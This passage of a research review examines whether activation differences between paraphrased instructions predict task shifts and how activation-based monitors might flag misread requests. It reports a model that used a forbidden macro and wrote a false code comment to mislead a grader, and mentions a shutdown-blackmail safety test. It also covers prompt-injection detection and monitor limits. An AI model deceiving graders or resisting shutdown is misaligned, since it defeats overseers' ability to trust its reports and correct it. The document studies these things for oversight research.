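The 73 percent overlap is compatible with the much lower overlap of function-vector heads that Davidson and colleagues found, because the two groups selected heads for different properties. An invented model with three heads shows how the choice of property can decide the result:

| Head | Names the task with examples | Names the task with an instruction | Causal effect with examples | Causal effect with an instruction |
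|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | No | No | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | No | No | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A researcher who selects heads by the words they produce will choose head A for both kinds of prompt and find complete overlap. If the researcher instead selects the head with the largest causal effect, they will choose B for examples and C for instructions, and find no overlap. The choice of property mattered in the same way when Opiełka and colleagues compared formats.

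The selection rules differ in other ways that widen the gap between the figures. A 10 percent threshold, unlike a top-20 list, sets no limit on the number of heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effects across many tasks, which favours general-purpose heads over heads that only output city names, for example. They also restored one head at a time, at its ordinary strength, while Yang and colleagues activated all the lexical task heads for a task together and scaled up their outputs.

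Even a single selection method can pick different sets of heads for the same task. Nam and colleagues also tuned their head multipliers ten times on each individual task, starting from different random points. On syntax questions in Llama-3.1-8B, only 1.4 percent of heads counted as helpful in all ten runs, but 68.5 percent did in at least one. The model seems to contain many overlapping groups of heads that are each sufficient for the task, so low overlap between two prompts' lists of heads is weak evidence that the prompts rely on entirely separate mechanisms.

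Lexical task heads can explain more about a failed paraphrase on some tasks than on others. When they recover 90 percent of performance on a task, a weak response from them is a plausible cause of the failure. If they recover only 10 percent, the cause is more probably in components that the word test doesn't detect, which may include the function-vector heads that differ between prompts.

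## Does internal divergence predict that the model will perform a different task?

A failed paraphrase may activate the right heads too weakly, or it may activate heads for another task. Either way, the model's internal state differs from its state under a wording that works, and the size of that difference might predict a drop in accuracy, a change of task or simply a change of answers. Answers can change without a drop in accuracy. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under one wording and misses a different 20 under another, 40 answers change but accuracy stays at 80%.

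Most of the relevant studies measure accuracy. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, predicted whether a response would follow its instruction. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted how accurately a model performs a task. Venkatesh recorded the model's answers to five wordings, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* measured changes in the probability of a single answer.

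No published study appears to have directly tested whether internal divergence between paraphrased instructions predicts that the model will perform a different task. In the closest evidence, Yang and colleagues found that misleading prompts strengthen the heads for a rival task, but those prompts contained ambiguous worked examples rather than paraphrased instructions.

### Five ways to ask for a count

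Venkatesh used five wordings to ask Llama-3.2-3B how many times "apple" appears in a list that contains it ten times, each time requesting only a number. For each wording, the table shows the number ranked highest by the logit lens at three points in the network, followed by the model's answer.

| Wording | After layer 11 | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears in this list | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
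| How many times does the word "apple" appear in the following list | 17 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List: … How many times does "apple" appear? | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" in this sequence | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Count "apple" in: … | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The number before layer 26 does little to predict the model's answer. Among the ten pairs of wordings, the answers differ in three of the four pairs whose numbers match and in five of the six whose numbers differ. A rule that 10 leads to a right answer and 8 to a wrong one would be correct for three of the five wordings, which is no better than guessing that the model always fails.

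Part of the problem is that the leading number alone doesn't show the size of its lead. For both wordings where 10, the right answer, led before layer 26, that layer's MLP raised the wrong answer's score relative to 10's, by 1.75 for the first wording and 1.06 for the second. If 10 had led by 1.5 in both cases, the wrong answer would have overtaken it for the first wording but not the second. The two states could therefore be very similar and still lead to different answers.

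The reading after layer 11 seems to predict failure better, but the match could be due to chance. The highest-ranked number at that layer is 14 for all three wordings that fail and for neither of the two that succeed. There are only ten ways to pick three wordings out of five, so a random choice would match the failures one time in ten, and a researcher who looks through many layers will probably find a match somewhere. The model also has no number as its top word until layer 22, and two of the three failing wordings then lead to 8, not 14.

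All these numbers are candidate answers, so they describe an answer state, not a task state. A change of task would not have been visible with this list either, because "count the apples" and "count the words" both give 10 when all ten words are "apple".

Another of Venkatesh's experiments shows why it helps to test a model on lists for which different tasks have different answers. When one of the ten words was "banana", Qwen2.5-3B answered 10 instead of 9, as if it were counting every word. But it answered 0 when every word was "banana", so it was not simply counting words.

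### What moves the answer between similar prompts

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* derives an upper limit on how much an answer's log-probability can change, based partly on the distance between the internal states. But it ranks kinds of rewording by distance alone and does not check which kinds changed more answers. The rankings also vary between models. In Qwen1.5-4B, replacing a token in the first half of the template with a synonym moved the state further than replacing one in the second half, but in the smaller Qwen1.5 models the order was reversed.

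The study's link to behaviour uses PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often two wordings of a question disagree on correctness:

S = average of |Y(i) − Y(j)| over all pairs of wordings i and j

Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If three of four wordings give the right answer, three of the six pairs disagree and the score S is 0.5. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if one is B and the other is C, so the score measures only changes in correctness. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit tended to have a higher score. But each family had only two or three models, and we can't use a correlation across models to predict which two wordings will disagree in any one of them.

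A change in an answer's probability doesn't always change the answer either. Suppose one template gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.20, while another gives them 0.06 and 0.02. The log-probability of each option falls by 2.3, close to the average difference of 2.49 that the study found between wordings in Qwen1.5-4B, but the model still prefers A. This could easily happen with the study's templates, because some end in "Answer:", which prompts the model for a letter, and others stop after the last option, where the model might write something else first.

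Two other results fit this explanation. The log-probability of a wrong option changed about as much between wordings as that of the right one. And in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in output scores than the question did. A template that makes every letter less likely would produce both results without changing which option the model prefers. The study may therefore have measured the effect of format as much as that of wording.

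### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo and colleagues looked for a direction in the internal states that separates prompts the model will follow from those it won't. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as drafting a résumé, with five types of instruction that a program could check, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. They trained a linear classifier on the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, in four models of up to 13 billion parameters.

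Heo and colleagues scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using early-layer states, the classifier scored 0.74 to 0.88 on writing tasks it had not seen, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on types of instruction it had not seen. Training on 25 types of instruction instead of five did not help much, and they conclude that no single direction represents compliance in general.

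The higher scores may owe something to the mix of instructions. Heo and colleagues split the data by writing task, so all five instruction types seem to appear in both the training and the test data. Suppose a model obeys 90 of 100 instructions of one type and 50 of 100 of another. A classifier that recognises only the type, and knows nothing else about the prompt, ranks a success above a failure with probability

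(90/140 × 50/60) + ½ × (90/140 × 10/60 + 50/140 × 50/60) ≈ 0.74

The first term covers pairs in which the easier type succeeds and the harder one fails, and the second covers ties. A predictor could therefore score 0.74 without any information about the individual prompt. Success rates did differ between types in at least one model, Phi-3-mini, which obeyed every instruction about how often to use a keyword. Scoring each type separately on unseen writing tasks would show how much predictive accuracy remains.

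The direction has some influence on behaviour. Adding it to the state raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58 to 64 percent in Mistral-7B, while random directions lowered it. The classifier was trained on the same prompts, but Heo and colleagues report only slightly weaker results with separate prompts.

They then tested which changes to a prompt shift the model's internal state along the compliance direction, using 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords. They made five versions of each prompt with new phrasing, five with a more familiar writing task and five with an easier instruction. For each kind of change, they averaged the states from the five versions and measured the cosine similarity between the shift from the original state and the compliance direction. Rephrasing gave the highest similarity in both Llama 2 models they tested.

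Heo and colleagues infer that phrasing is crucial to whether a model complies. But they do not report whether the models followed the rephrased prompts more or less often than the originals, and averaging five rephrasings hides any differences between them. Some rephrasings may also have changed the request. In one published example, a list of keywords to include becomes "coding, Python, computer, or experience", which could mean that one of the words is enough.

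### How well a task can be decoded

A classifier can also try to identify the task itself. Han and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B worked examples of 12 tasks. In six of them the model had to pick out the first word of a certain kind from a sentence, such as the first noun or the first verb. In the other six it had to combine two binary numbers with an operation such as AND or OR. They took 100 internal states per task and predicted the task of each one by a majority vote among the ten most similar other states. Task decodability is the share of these predictions that are correct:

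TD = (number of states assigned to the right task) / (number of states)

If the vote assigns 70 of 100 "first noun" states to that task, the task scores 0.70. The model was generally more accurate on tasks with higher scores, as were Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-70B.

Han and colleagues also changed the model or the prompt and measured the average decodability and accuracy again.

| Change | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: decodability | Binary tasks: accuracy |
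|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Further training of the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Further training of the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Additional prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues take these results as support for a causal link, but the table also shows that decodability does not fully determine accuracy. Additional prompting made the word tasks almost perfectly decodable, yet the model still got about two thirds of the answers wrong. Training the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on the binary tasks without affecting decodability, because the researchers measured decodability in earlier layers. Later processing can therefore still fail often when a task is easy to decode.

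Decodability is measured for a whole task, so a correlation across tasks doesn't show which wording of one task will fail. The same vote could be applied to single prompts, though. The word tasks would suit this well because we can tell from the answer which task the model performed. In "The old dog slept", the first adjective is "old", the first noun is "dog" and the first verb is "slept". If a state for "first adjective" fell among the "first noun" states and the model answered "dog", that would be evidence of a task shift. However, Han and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong.

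Their experiment with a small transformer comes closer to linking internal states with the procedure a model uses. They trained the transformer from scratch on four regression tasks, each depending on a different set of 4 of the 16 input numbers. Partway through training, three of the tasks shared one cluster of internal states. Replacing a state with the average for another task in that cluster did not increase error, but replacing it with an average from outside the cluster increased error greatly. By the end of training, each task had its own cluster, and replacing a state with the average for any other task greatly increased error. In this network, a difference between clusters did predict a difference in procedure. It is unknown whether the internal differences between paraphrases in a large language model also predict a difference in procedure.

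### When difficulty does the predicting

A classifier that predicts whether a model will answer correctly can succeed by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) investigated this in a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin used a linear classifier to predict whether the model's eventual answer to a logic question would be right, based on its internal states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Kirin included only responses that had not yet stated an answer by that point.

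On the first set of questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's probabilities for its own tokens had an AUROC of 0.515. On a second set of 1,164 questions, adding the internal states to those probabilities improved the AUROC by 0.153. Kirin then added six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, to the baseline. With this baseline, the internal states improved the AUROC by only 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin also changed how the combined predictor was built, so question difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

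Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the internal classifier gave the right answer the higher score 74 percent of the time. The internal states therefore contained some information beyond difficulty, but so did the visible text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens scored 75 percent. Both classifiers seem to have detected responses that were about to answer too early. In a larger set of pairs, the internal classifier was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer came earlier than the right one and 52 percent of the time when it did not.

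*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Accuracy ranged from 19.5 to 62.2 percent across three categories of question. Adding internal states to a baseline that already included the category improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points.

A study of paraphrases could control for input difficulty by giving every wording the same inputs. Differences between tasks could still create a misleading correlation, as they did in Nadaf's three-task study.

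### How to test for a task shift directly

A direct test needs many paraphrases of each instruction, including ones that make the model fail, and people should confirm that they all describe the same task. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) is a partial precedent from robotics. It started with 20 rewordings for each of 18 instructions, ranging from synonym swaps to descriptions of the desired outcome, and grouped them by how far the text was from the original. It then checked whether the model's predicted goal was closest to the final state of the instructed task or to a state from another task in the same scene. This identifies which task the predicted goal matches, but it does not test whether internal distance predicts a mistake.

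For a language model, the researchers would choose inputs for which the intended task and likely alternative tasks have different answers. They would exclude the Hwasong-6 missile, for example, because the answer wouldn't show which task the model had performed. They would then classify each answer as matching the intended task, a named alternative or neither, to distinguish a task shift from a drop in accuracy.

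The researchers would measure the distance between the model's internal state under each rewording and its state under a reference wording that reliably works, averaged over the inputs. They would choose the layers in advance, using separate tasks, and end every prompt with the same tokens. Cosine similarity may not be enough on its own, because Nadaf found that it adds little to predictions of transfer. Loosely following Han and colleagues, they could also check whether the state under the rewording is closer to typical states for the intended task or for a competing one.

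Studies should also compare how well internal distance predicts a change of task with how well a measure that uses only the text does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* provides a template for this comparison. It trained Qwen2.5 models on answers in capital letters, with an instruction to capitalise in every prompt, then tested which other instructions brought the capitals back.

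In the seven-billion-parameter model, similarity to the internal states from training had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how often the model used capitals, compared with −0.24 for text similarity. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for each training dataset and averaged them, so differences between datasets could not create a trend. But the instructions were not paraphrases. Some told the model not to use capitals, and such an instruction can be worded like the original but mean the opposite. Text similarity may predict the model's behavior much better when all the wordings mean the same thing.

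Six invented pairs show how the scoring would work. Each compares a rewording with the reference wording for its task.

| Intended task | Internal distance | Text distance | Task performed under the rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.10 | 0.10 | Antonyms |
| Antonyms | 0.20 | 0.50 | Synonyms |
| Antonyms | 0.30 | 0.30 | Antonyms |
| Makers | 0.60 | 0.40 | Countries |
| Makers | 0.70 | 0.35 | Makers |
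| Makers | 0.80 | 0.20 | Countries |

A distance that predicts task shifts should be larger for rewordings that shift the task than for those that don't. Three of the six rewordings shift the task, which gives nine pairs of a rewording that shifts it and one that doesn't. Internal distance ranks six of the pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. But five pairs compare a rewording of the antonym task with one of the maker task, and the maker rewordings have both larger distances and more shifts. In the four pairs within a task, internal distance ranks two correctly, which is no better than chance, and text distance ranks three correctly.

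A real test would need far more tasks than this, and enough cases where the model shifts to a different task. Twelve tasks with 20 wordings each would give 2,280 within-task pairs, but pairs that share a wording or a task are not independent. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) faced the same problem when it tested whether robot models were more likely to carry out an instruction if a classifier could correctly read its target from the first camera image. Its significance test kept all the instructions for a scene together, and with only 15 scenes the associations were not significant. A paraphrase study would also have to estimate uncertainty with the task as the unit, so adding more wordings of "give the antonym" would help less than adding new tasks.

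## Could internal divergence flag a misread instruction?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to archive last year's reports, and the model interprets this as a request to delete them. If its activations revealed the mistake, a monitor could intervene before the model deleted the files. No one appears to have tested such a monitor on misread instructions, and there is still only indirect evidence that internal divergence predicts a change of task. But researchers have built most of the components it would need for other purposes.

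### The steps of a monitor

1. Choose a layer and a token at which to record the model's state. The last token of the request is the usual choice.
2. Choose a reference to compare that state with.
3. Measure the difference, for example as 1 minus the cosine similarity, after subtracting the average state over many ordinary requests.
4. Set a threshold, using requests that people have already marked as read correctly or misread.
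5. When the difference exceeds the threshold, ask the user what they meant or run the request again in other words.

The choice of reference matters most, because the activations don't contain the user's intention. A large difference shows only that the model's state is unlike the reference, so the reference has to stand in for what the user wanted. The choice of reference also limits what the user can learn from an alarm. A distance is a single number, but if a monitor identified two competing tasks, the user could be asked "Do you want the company or the country?"

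### Paraphrases of the same request

One could have a model paraphrase the request several times, then compare the internal state under the original wording with the state under each paraphrase. In this invented example, the user wants to know who makes a product. The state is (1, 0) when the model represents the task as naming a maker and (0, 1) when it represents the task as naming a country. The threshold is 0.5.

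| Reading of the original | Readings of three paraphrases | Average distance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Maker, maker, maker | 0 | No |
| Country | Maker, maker, maker | 1 | Yes |
| Maker | Maker, country, country | 0.67 | Yes |
| Country | Country, country, country | 0 | No |

The alarm in the third row is false, because the model had read the original correctly. Running the request again and going with the majority would make things worse. In the last row, the model misreads every wording in the same way, so there is no alarm.

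Such agreement is likely when all the wordings share the cause of the misreading. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a misleading worked example led the model to name countries, and rewording an instruction placed above that example would not change the example. If the monitored model also writes the paraphrases, it may build its own misreading into all of them.

### A library of known tasks

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, describe ELIA, a web application that compares a prompt with stored task categories. For each category, such as summarisation or country capitals, they averaged the final-layer state of OLMo-2 7B at the last token of several example prompts. ELIA then computes the cosine similarity between a new prompt's state and each average. "The capital of France is" scored highly on "Country Capitals" but also on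 "Next Item".

Eidt and Feldhus built ELIA to explain models to non-specialists and did not test it on misread instructions. They checked whether its automatically written explanations matched the similarity data, and 44 of 48 claims about categories did. This doesn't show that the nearest category is the task the model then performs. ELIA also compares whole states from the final layer, which largely reflect the next word. Two prompts that both lead to "Paris" might look alike there even if one asks for the capital of France and the other for the city with the Eiffel Tower.

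A library can suggest which task the model is performing, but not which one the user wanted. If the model reads a request for a maker as a request for a country, its state may fall in the middle of the "country" category, and a monitor that measures only the distance to the nearest category won't flag the error. The monitor would also need a second label, perhaps from a classifier given only the text of the request, so that it could raise an alarm when that label differs from the nearest category.

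Even then, it would miss misreadings within a category. A model that overlooks "without naming anyone" in a request for a summary is still summarising, so its state may still match the expected category. Unfamiliar tasks can cause false alarms, because the model's state may lie far from every category even when it has understood the request.

### The model's own earlier state

A model's state earlier in the same conversation can also serve as the reference. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used it in *Get my drift?* to detect prompt injection, an attack that places an instruction in text the user wants processed, such as a web page. They recorded the last token's state with only the user's request in the context, recorded it again with the web page added, and subtracted the first from the second. They then used a linear classifier to predict from the difference whether the page contained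 an instruction.

The classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on types of attack it had not seen in training. The score varied by layer, and in Llama-3 70B it was 0.994 at layer 15 but 0.933 at the last layer. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, the classifier for a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.934, and retraining raised this to 0.989. Abdelnabi and colleagues also organised a public competition for attacks designed to evade defences like theirs.

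A second version of the method measured the distance between the two states, but it would be hard to set one threshold that works in all cases. For clean texts, the average distance was 0.20 in Llama-3 8B and 0.55 in Mixtral 8x7B. For texts with an injected instruction, it was 1.30 and 1.57. A threshold of 0.5 would suit Llama-3 but flag the average clean text in Mixtral. The distance also depends on the kind of text and the prompt. When the user asked Mixtral to summarise ordinary chat logs, which are full of requests, the average was 1.15. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt included an emphatic instruction to ignore any requests in the log.

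This method has two limitations for detecting misread instructions. The distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction, so they seem to indicate that the model has registered another instruction, not that it has changed task. The method also treats the first state as correct, so if the model misreads the user's request from the start, both states contain the misreading and the subtraction removes it. The method might still catch a misreading that develops later, such as when a long document leads the model away from the original request.

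### Decoding the state into words

If a decoder could translate the state into a sentence, the user could check the model's reading directly. Lexical task heads offer a one-word version of this, such as "country". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that produces several short paragraphs. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards them for making this error small:

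error = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

One case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes close to a misread request. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a transcript where it switched to Russian, the decoded text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the decoded text mentioned the language the model was about to use early and often, while other foreign languages rarely came up. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

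The model had misinterpreted what the user wanted, and the decoder detected this in advance. But the researchers already knew which transcripts had gone wrong, so we can't estimate from this case how many such mistakes the decoder would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

The training reward doesn't require the verbaliser's descriptions to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "horse racing" whenever the model is looking for an antonym and "gardening" whenever it is looking for a synonym. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover both states perfectly. A monitor could still use the descriptions to detect that two wordings produce different states, but the user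 would learn nothing about the task from them.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) came close to this extreme by training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, only 0.7 percent of the autoencoder's statements fitted the text, yet it accounted for 68 percent of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that started from ordinary descriptions accounted for 70 percent, and 7.6 percent of its statements fitted the text. Both often got the text's last word right, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. About a text's theme, 64 percent of its claims are correct, compared with 24 percent of its claims about details.

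Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. In the autoencoders' descriptions, 76 to 93 percent of claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text given to the model. When the researchers trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. Still, another language model given only the descriptions could often predict whether the original model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

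This test could also count a correct report of a misreading as unsupported. A judge who compares the claim "The user is a native Russian speaker" with an English prompt would reject it because it appears nowhere in the prompt, even if the model had inferred it. Similarly, a monitor that raises an alarm when the decoded task disagrees with the request couldn't distinguish a real misreading from an invented description, since both would disagree with the request.

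A decoder's output can also hide a misreading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier decoders on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better decoder averaged 64 percent with activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that model also scored 64 percent when given only the original text. In further tests, decoders often answered from their own knowledge instead of the target model's. A decoder might likewise recover the words of a request from the activations, interpret them correctly itself, and report "name the maker" even if the target model was about to name a country.

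*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first reconstructs the source text from the activation, then has a second model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. The reconstruction might show that a word such as "not" is missing from the activation, but even a perfect reconstruction of the instruction wouldn't show how the model had understood it.

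Compute may be less of an obstacle than faithfulness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the method impractical for every token of a long transcript, because describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens. A monitor that decoded only the last token of each request would need just one description per request.

### What cheaper checks already catch

Users can also check how a model interpreted an instruction without access to its activations. They can compare its answers to several paraphrases, look at the probabilities it assigns to its answers, or ask it to restate the task.

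Comparing answers, like comparing states, won't reveal a misreading if the model misreads every paraphrase in the same way. But it avoids false alarms from internal differences that don't affect the answer. It works best for short answers, because two good essays on the same topic will differ anyway.

Comparing the model's internal states can reveal differences that don't show in its answers. If one wording leads the model to choose the even number from [6, 3] and another leads it to choose the first number, both answers are 6, but the answers would differ for [3, 6]. A more practical advantage is that the model only has to read the prompt, so the check can run before a long answer or an irreversible action.

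A model's output probabilities may already contain much of the information a classifier finds in its internal states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear classifier on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887. "Yes" always had the higher score, but its lead tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. For example, if the lead is 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one, accepting "yes" only when the lead is at least 4 classifies both correctly. A correction of this kind raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

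In the eight-billion-parameter version, the internal classifier's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. It was larger on a task of following short routes on a grid, at 0.70 compared with 0.59. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing the two measures before concluding that a model conceals information, and a monitor for misread instructions should have to pass the same comparison. However, their study concerns whether an answer is right, not which task the model is performing. A model that is naming countries by mistake may give "America" a high probability, and a monitor can't detect the mistake from that probability alone.

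If the model restates the task, the user can compare its reading with what they meant and catch a misreading that all the paraphrases share. Abdelnabi and colleagues found this method unreliable because the models they tested often gave generic replies, such as a promise to provide accurate information, and occasionally invented instructions. Newer models may do better, but a model can also repeat the words of the request and then do something else.

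Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add two reasons for caution when they discuss asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested. When the model answers a follow-up question, it may draw conclusions that it had not drawn when it acted, and it may not report honestly. Decoders have a similar weakness when they answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. In one such decoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by as much as 10 percent.

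Access to a model's internals would be most useful when the model restates the task correctly but is about to perform a different one. How often that happens is unknown.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if misreadings are rare. Suppose a model misreads 2 percent of requests, and a monitor detects 90 percent of the misreadings but also flags 5 percent of the requests that the model reads correctly. Out of 1,000 requests, the results would be:

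| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | 18 | 2 |
| Read correctly | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, are correct, so the user would have to answer 49 needless questions. That may be acceptable before the model deletes files, but not before it names an antonym.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few misreadings. If the monitor caught every misreading, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 27 to 29 percent (20 of 69). If it instead flagged only 1 percent of correctly read requests, the share would rise to about 65 percent. Applying a second check with the same error rates to only the flagged requests would raise it from 27 to 87 percent, but the two checks together would catch only 81 percent of misreadings. This assumes the checks' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both use the same activations.

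The rates in the example are also hard to achieve. If the monitor's scores for misread and correctly read requests followed two bell curves of the same width, catching 90 percent of misread requests while flagging only 5 percent of correctly read ones would require an AUROC of about 0.98. Abdelnabi and colleagues exceeded that for injected instructions, but Heo and colleagues' compliance classifier did little better than guessing on new types of instruction.

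### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents take many actions, so either can restate or revise the task along the way. The internal state at the end of the request reflects only the first reading. A later state may differ because the model has strayed from the task, corrected an early mistake, or moved on from finding a bug to fixing it. Repeated checks also raise more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent false alarm rate, 20 independent checks would flag about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) of the runs without a misreading at least once.

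A misread instruction may be easier to detect in the text a model writes than in its activations. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared less often in the decoded activations than in the responses themselves. Even decoding the tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not reveal it.

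A monitor would also have to distinguish misreading from disobedience. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The decoded text described this as a way to mislead a grader. The model had apparently understood the instruction, so asking the user to clarify it would not have helped.

For agents, most of the evidence is about failure in general rather than misread instructions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two models that had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The classifiers used states from after one to ten turns. When successful and failed attempts at the same task were compared, the average AUROC was 0.513 for one model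 and 0.509 for the other, barely better than guessing. In simulations with one of the models, stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only when the AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Other predictors had looked much better because their developers pooled the tasks, so a predictor could score higher by recognising the harder ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that predictions based on the agent's visible behaviour improved as the run went on, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten in one collection, and were better for weaker agents.

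These figures may not apply to misread instructions, because the comparison uses only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. If the wording of a task misleads an agent in all ten attempts, they all fail and the analysis excludes the task.
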